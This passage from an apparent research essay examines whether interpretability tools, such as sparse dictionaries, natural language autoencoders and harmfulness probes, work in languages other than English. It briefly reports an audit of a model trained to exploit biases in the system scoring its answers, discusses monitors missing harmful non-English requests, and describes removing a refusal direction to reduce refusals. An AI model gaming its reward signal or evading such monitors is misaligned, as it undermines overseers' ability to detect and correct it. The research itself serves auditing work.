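The probe does worse on rarer languages, and differences in token count account for roughly half of this relation. Telugu needs about eight tokens for each English word, while Mandarin needs about one. The probe reads only the last token, where the signal may be weaker when the request is spread over many more tokens.

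The dictionary features that best predict whether an answer will be harmful differ between languages. Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, picked the five features at each layer that best predicted a harmful answer and the five that best predicted a harmless one, separately for eight languages and three models. Languages shared these features most in the middle layers, but the features predicted the answers best in the late layers. English features were the least similar to those of the other languages. A monitor built from the best late-layer features for English would therefore often leave out the best ones for Hindi or Arabic.

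The English list might still work in those languages. Each list has only five features, so an English feature that ranks sixth in Hindi counts as not shared even if it is almost as good as the fifth. Upadhyaya and Sikdar also chose features by whether the model's own answer was harmful, which depends on how often it refuses in each language. A more informative test would apply the English list unchanged to Hindi prompts and measure how many harmful answers it predicts.

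### Descriptions instead of features

Natural language autoencoders avoid fixed features altogether. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. One copy receives a vector h and writes a description z of it. The other, cut off at the layer that h came from, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training makes the error

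‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

as small as possible. The description thus does the job of the active features in a sparse dictionary, but no list limits what it can mention and no feature has a threshold to clear. In the autoencoders tested for Anthropic's Claude models, the rebuilt vectors accounted for 60 to 80 per cent of the variance.

The training text may matter less for this method. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit known biases in the system that scores its answers. They trained both an autoencoder and a sparse dictionary on general text that never mentioned these biases. The autoencoder's descriptions still referred to the biases and sometimes named the fictitious study from which the model had learned about them. The dictionary had features only for individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes. The autoencoder had an advantage because it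 started as a copy of the audited model, which had already learned about the study. It might therefore also describe a Korean concept that its own training text never mentions, if the audited model has learned that concept.

But the method may have its own English bias. Before the main training, both copies learn from English summaries that another Claude model wrote, and the descriptions keep that style. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a version for Qwen3-8B trained on vectors from FineWeb, a corpus of English web pages. Such an autoencoder would have seen very little Thai text, and the training doesn't require its descriptions to be equally accurate for vectors from that text.

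The published tests involving other languages don't settle this. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Korean or another language, and the descriptions mentioned the right language well before the answer began. This helped Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trace the problem to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. The descriptions can therefore identify a language the model is about to use, but the prompts in this case were in English. In another test, translating the descriptions into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so the second copy relies on more than the English wording. But that test changed only the language of the descriptions, not the language of the text they described.

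Errors in the descriptions may also be harder to notice than a feature that doesn't fire. For a passage about Korean court history, the descriptions got the subject right but named a historical source the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than specific details. If descriptions of Thai text were vaguer or more often wrong than those of English text, an auditor who can't read Thai would have trouble noticing.

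Karne's sentences would also make a good test here. One could describe the vectors for the same Serbian sentence in both scripts, have a judge compare the descriptions with the sentence's content, and measure the reconstruction error for each script. Low reconstruction error alone wouldn't be enough. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a finding that much of the reconstruction quality comes from plain summaries of the preceding prompt. In either script, such a summary could miss the concept an auditor is looking for.

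## What happens to a concept that is rare or absent in English text?

Most of what Karne's test sentences describe is probably common in English text. An English-trained dictionary is more likely to fail on concepts that its training text seldom or never mentions. There are several ways this can happen:

- A word has no English equivalent, but English has the ideas it is made of. The German "Waldeinsamkeit" means the feeling of being alone in the woods and close to nature.
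- People discuss a person, place, event or slang term almost only in one language. Tobias Meister, the usual German voice of Brad Pitt, is well known in Germany and hardly mentioned elsewhere.
- A language marks a grammatical distinction that English grammar doesn't. Turkish verbs, for example, can show whether the speaker saw an event or only heard about it.
- English has the concept, but the sample of English used for the dictionary happens to leave it out.

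### Words without an English equivalent

Dumas and colleagues, whose averaging experiment used everyday concepts like BOOK, mention "Waldeinsamkeit" as the kind of word they did not study.

Some evidence comes from words for emotions. Jung, Cohen and Bergen (2026), in *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs*, compared Korean and English adjectives, including 19 Korean words with no single-word English equivalent and 27 English words with no Korean one. They put each adjective into the sentence "I am X" or its Korean counterpart, took the model's vector for the adjective, and measured its similarity to the nearest adjective in the other language. They did this in 4,000 ways for each language, varying the model, layer, vector processing and sample of words. Words without an equivalent were further from their nearest neighbour than words with one in 94 per cent of the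 Korean tests and 97 per cent of the English ones. A classifier that combined the measurements separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.81 for Korean and 0.76 for English.

So these models don't simply give a Korean emotion word the vector of the closest English one. But the vectors came from the first layer or the last few, where languages usually share the least, so the words' vectors could still merge in the middle layers. The models were also trained only on Korean and English, so their training data probably included far more Korean than Llama's or Gemma's.

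The comparison also covered only single words. "Waldeinsamkeit" could be far from every English word and still be close to an English phrase, and the phrase matters more for a dictionary. English text mentions forests, solitude and love of nature often enough for an English-trained dictionary to have features for all three. One could record which features fire on "Waldeinsamkeit" in a German sentence, then compare them with the features that fire on two English descriptions, one of the feeling and one of loneliness in a city. If the overlap is much larger with the first description, the dictionary captures the concept through its parts. "Schadenfreude", a popular example of an untranslatable word, would be a poor choice for this test because English has borrowed it.

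### Facts known in one language

A model can know a fact in one language and fail to produce it in another. *ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 384 questions about articles that exist in only one of 12 Wikipedias, asking each question in all 12 languages. When GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro, the best of the models tested in early 2025, could answer a question in its original language, they could answer it in another language about two thirds of the time.

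Rates were much higher between languages that share a script. Gemini 2.0 Pro's rate was 100 per cent from German to Indonesian, which share a script, and 23.5 per cent from Portuguese to Japanese, which do not. Only 16 of the questions were German, however. Some of the missing facts were in the model but hard to retrieve. Gemini 2.0 Flash's average rate rose from 62 to 70 per cent when the prompt named the language in which the fact is known.

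The absence of a Wikipedia article doesn't prove that the model never saw the fact in that language, so the true rate of transfer may be lower. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, avoided this problem by inventing the facts. They trained models from scratch on two languages and inserted 2,048 facts about things that don't exist, such as a company called Cultramive that sells silver-plated bicycles. Each fact appeared about 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language. They then fitted the equation

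accuracy in A = α + β_A·(mentions in A) + β_B·(mentions in B)

The ratio β_B ÷ β_A measures how much a mention in language B helps a model answer questions in language A, relative to a mention in A. For English and Arabic, the ratio averaged over both directions was 0.9 per cent in a model with 360 million parameters and 5.9 per cent in one with 7 billion. At 5.9 per cent, 1,000 mentions in Arabic would help with an English question about as much as 59 mentions in English. These estimates are rough because accuracy doesn't rise in a straight line with the number of mentions.

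Differences in grammar or culture can't fully explain the lack of transfer. Gaber and colleagues also trained models on two copies of English that differed only in their tokens, and again found no transfer. When matching tokens shared half the numbers in their starting vectors, the value of a mention in the other copy rose to 83 per cent.

Frequency may explain why this seems to conflict with the patching experiments, in which one averaged vector for BOOK works in many languages. Every language mentions books often and in similar contexts, so a model has many chances to align the words, but it has few chances to do so for a rare fact. The models that Gaber and colleagues trained were also small and saw much less text than commercial ones.

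Two other studies suggest that models can sometimes use facts learned in English when answering in other languages. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), researchers removed all Persian mentions of certain entities before training a model further on Persian text. Of the questions about those entities that the model could answer in English, it could then answer about 40 per cent in Persian. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that recall in OLMo-7B depends mainly on how often a fact occurs, whatever the language. Some rare facts in other languages seem to come from English, especially facts involving names. For jeonse, the transfer would have to go the other way, from Korean to English.

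If a model doesn't apply what it learned in one language to another, counting English mentions can overestimate what a dictionary will learn. Suppose English film credits name the German voice actor Tobias Meister a few hundred times, but the model learned who he is from German text and doesn't use that knowledge when processing English. Its vector for the English mention then represents little more than a German name, and a dictionary trained on such vectors can't learn a feature specific to him. Wrong answers to English questions about Meister don't prove that this happens, though, because a model might recognise him and still fail to retrieve a particular fact.

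### Foreign customs described in English

Dictionaries trained mostly on English contain features for some foreign concepts. Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, ran 4,334 statements about 22 countries through Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They picked out the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope features most informative about which country a statement concerns. One Gemma feature, for olives and olive oil, is common to Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey. Others are specific to one country, such as a feature for Japanese government.

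Some of the shared features are very broad. For example, China, Japan, South Korea and Thailand share a feature for Asian cultural elements and another for places in China. If only those features fired on a Korean custom, an auditor would learn little about the custom.

Khanuja and colleagues also used the features to steer the models towards a country. For Gemma 2 9B, they compared stories generated with steering from prompts that didn't name the country to stories generated without steering from prompts that did. Two judge models rated the steered text as having rarer cultural content in 53 per cent of comparisons, and the unsteered text in 17 per cent. Khanuja and colleagues conclude that models often have rare cultural knowledge that ordinary prompts don't bring out. But each steering vector combines many features, so these results don't show that any single feature tracks a particular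 custom.

Knowledge can also be present in a model without affecting its answer. Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, asked models for advice in 9,261 situations from 75 countries. One concerns a birthday present in Indonesia, where the host should put it aside and open it later. When the prompt stated the opposite of the real custom, only 18 per cent of Llama's answers and 14 per cent of Gemma's followed the real one. Blocking the models' attention to the false statement raised these figures to 58 and 66.5 per cent, almost the same as when the prompt contained no such statement. An answer that doesn't follow a custom is therefore weak evidence that the model's vectors don't represent it.

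When the prompt named no country, the models behaved much as if the setting were the United States. Naming the United States changed their vectors less than naming any other country did. This is a bias in content rather than in words, like Llama 2's initial preference for September as the start of the Japanese school year.

Both studies describe the customs in English, so they cover only customs that someone has written about in English. Finding features for customs that no one has described in English would require a search that doesn't depend on how often a feature fires. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) makes this point about neurons, because only some tokens in a text express anything about a culture, whereas every token is in some language. It instead estimates how much each neuron contributes to answers about culture. The search would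 also have to separate culture from language, as *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) tries to do for neurons, because a feature that seems to track Korean customs might only be detecting Korean text.

### Grammar that English lacks

Turkish speakers say "geldi" if they saw someone arrive and "gelmiş" if they heard about it or worked it out. Linguists call this distinction evidentiality. English verbs have no such ending, but English can express the same idea with "apparently" or "I hear that". A dictionary trained on English text could cover the Turkish ending if the model represents it along the same direction as those English words.

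The closest evidence concerns other kinds of grammar. Brinkmann and colleagues found a gender feature, so a dictionary trained mostly on English can learn a distinction that English hardly marks. Andrylie and colleagues found language-specific features in Gemma Scope dictionaries, but such features may only indicate that a text is in Turkish. The patching results for nouns may not apply to verb endings, because different classes of words may behave differently. Körner and colleagues tested only nouns for this reason.

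A grammatical ending may be common enough for a dictionary to learn even when its language is rare in the training text. Suppose that a dictionary is trained on 4 billion tokens, of which 0.01 per cent are Turkish, and that one Turkish token in 50 has the hearsay ending. The text then contains 400,000 Turkish tokens and 8,000 examples of the ending, or one example per 500,000 tokens overall. By the rule of thumb from *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a dictionary with about 500,000 live features would have an even chance of learning a feature for the ending. A concept that occurs once per 100,000 Turkish tokens, the rate assumed earlier for a rare concept in its own language, would appear only four times in those 400,000 tokens.

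Pairs of Turkish sentences that differ only in this ending would make a good test. If the features that distinguish "gelmiş" from "geldi" also distinguish English sentences with and without "apparently", the dictionary has a shared feature for hearsay. If those features fire only in Turkish, the dictionary has learned the ending from the little Turkish in its training text.

### Refusal as a concept missing from web text

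English speakers and English-language chatbots often refuse harmful requests, but ordinary web pages contain few examples of refusal. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, by Kissane and colleagues, examines how this scarcity affects a dictionary. The researchers trained one dictionary on web pages and another on chat data, using vectors from the middle of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. Each dictionary has 32,768 features and was trained on 400 million tokens. The web pages were formatted as chat instructions too, so formatting can't explain the difference between the dictionaries.

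They computed a refusal direction r from the vectors at the end of 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, much as Aziz and colleagues computed their harmfulness direction. They then tested how closely a few features from each dictionary could reproduce r. The web dictionary needed more than 32 features to do better than a single feature from the chat dictionary. Yet on chat text, the web dictionary explained only 6 percentage points less of the variance. A modest loss in reconstruction coverage can therefore accompany a much larger loss in feature coverage.

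The web feature closest to r fires on words like "bomb" and "terrorists", and seems to represent references to harm in general. The closest chat feature fires mainly at the end of harmful requests, just before the model would refuse. On 100 harmful instructions, removing the chat feature's direction from the model prevented more refusals than removing the web feature's, and slightly more than removing r. The web dictionary had merged refusal into a broader concept, much as an English-trained dictionary might merge jeonse into rental deposits. Here we know the fault was in the dictionary because r comes from the model's own vectors.

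Kissane and colleagues also trained dictionaries on the base model, the version before chat training. A dictionary trained on the base model's vectors for chat text reproduced r better than one trained on the chat model's vectors for web text, so for this concept the text mattered more than the version of the model. A dictionary trained on only 100 million tokens of users' instructions also reproduced r better than the web dictionary.

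These results all come from one small model and one training run per dictionary. A later paper, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), also complicates the idea of a single refusal direction by describing several different directions that all make the model refuse more. They differ mostly in how the model refuses, for example by citing a policy or asking for more context. The web dictionary might therefore do better on some kinds of refusal than on others.

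Muhamed and colleagues also found that specialised text helps, in their case with rare words in physics papers. *Domain specific SAEs*, an earlier post by Jacob Drori, compares several ways to specialise a dictionary for Gemma 2B. Fine-tuning a general dictionary on text from the domain, or training a new one on that text alone, best preserved the model's predictions. Another method found features that were rarer and less like those of the general dictionary. The methods that best preserve predictions may therefore not be the best for finding rare concepts.

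The analogy with language is closest for concepts that English has but the dictionary's sample leaves out. It is weaker for jeonse, because refusal is common in chat data, while jeonse would still be fairly rare in Korean text. Adding Korean might therefore improve the reconstruction of Korean sentences in general without producing a jeonse feature. Kissane and colleagues didn't test whether a feature learned in one language fires in another, so we can't tell from their results whether the language part of a vector would stop such a feature from firing.

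### An experiment with matched dictionaries

The dictionaries in *Multilingual Steering by Design* differ in the languages of their training text, but the researchers didn't control which concepts the text mentions. A more direct experiment could go as follows, with Korean as the other language:

1. Take a multilingual model with public training text, such as Apertus, and count how often candidate concepts occur in Korean and in English. Choose 50 that are common in Korean and rare in English, and 50 that are common in both.
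2. Remove every mention of the rare concepts from a sample of English text. For jeonse this includes the Korean word, its spellings in Latin letters, and descriptions such as "a lease with one large deposit". Replace each removed passage with another about renting, so that the general topic stays equally common.
3. Train four dictionaries on the same layer, with the same size, settings and number of tokens. Repeat each training run a few times to see how much the results vary by chance.
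4. Test them on new Korean sentences that describe each concept without naming it, and on similar sentences about something else, such as an ordinary deposit.

The dictionaries would differ only in their training text:

| Dictionary | Training text | Mentions of the rare concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | English | none |
| Translated mentions | English | added in English translation |
| Korean without mentions | English and Korean | none |
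| Korean with mentions | English and Korean | in Korean only |

Each concept should occur as often in the second dictionary's training text as in the fourth's. If a fifth of that text is Korean and a concept occurs once per 10,000 Korean tokens, both dictionaries also need well over 50,000 live features, by the same rule of thumb.

To measure reconstruction coverage, one could check how much of the difference between jeonse and an ordinary deposit survives:

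v = average vector for jeonse sentences − average vector for deposit sentences

v̂ = the same difference, computed from the dictionary's reconstructions

coverage = 1 − ‖v − v̂‖² ÷ ‖v‖²

This is better than the error on whole vectors because any error that all Korean sentences share cancels out. To test feature coverage, one could use half of the sentences to find the feature that best separates jeonse from deposits, measure its miss and false alarm rates on the other half, and then repeat the test with sets of up to five features. The classifier test suggested earlier for jeonse would show whether the model's own vectors contain the distinction.

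The pictures of the concept space predict different results on the Korean sentences:

| Picture | Common concepts, baseline dictionary | Rare concepts, translated mentions | Rare concepts, Korean mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-centred, with jeonse blurred into "deposit" | captured | missed, and the classifier fails too | missed, and the classifier fails too |
| English-centred, with the difference in a Korean-only direction | captured | missed | captured |
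| Language-neutral | captured, perhaps with more misses than in English | captured, perhaps with more misses than in English | captured |
| Separate spaces | missed | missed | captured |

Training the dictionary on translated mentions of jeonse is the most informative condition. If the dictionary learns a feature from these English passages that also fires on Korean descriptions, the two languages must share that direction. If it learns the feature only from Korean passages, the direction is specific to Korean, regardless of what the logit lens shows.

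The dictionary trained on Korean text without mentions of the concept would show how much of the improvement comes from Korean text in general. If it has a lower miss rate than the baseline on common concepts, the part of the vectors that encodes language was probably keeping English features from activating.

The baseline might also reconstruct v well without any single feature for the concept. That would suggest the concept is a combination of familiar parts, as one might expect for "Waldeinsamkeit". Five features together might then be enough to detect it.

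Researchers can't vary how often a model saw a real concept, but they could insert invented concepts into a new model's training text, as Gaber and colleagues did. Some could be frequent in the model's training text but absent from the dictionary's, and others the reverse. This would show which frequency determines whether a concept gets a feature, a question that *Scaling Monosemanticity* left open. Small models share so little knowledge between languages that their results may favour the view that languages occupy separate spaces, so researchers would need to repeat the experiment with a larger model.
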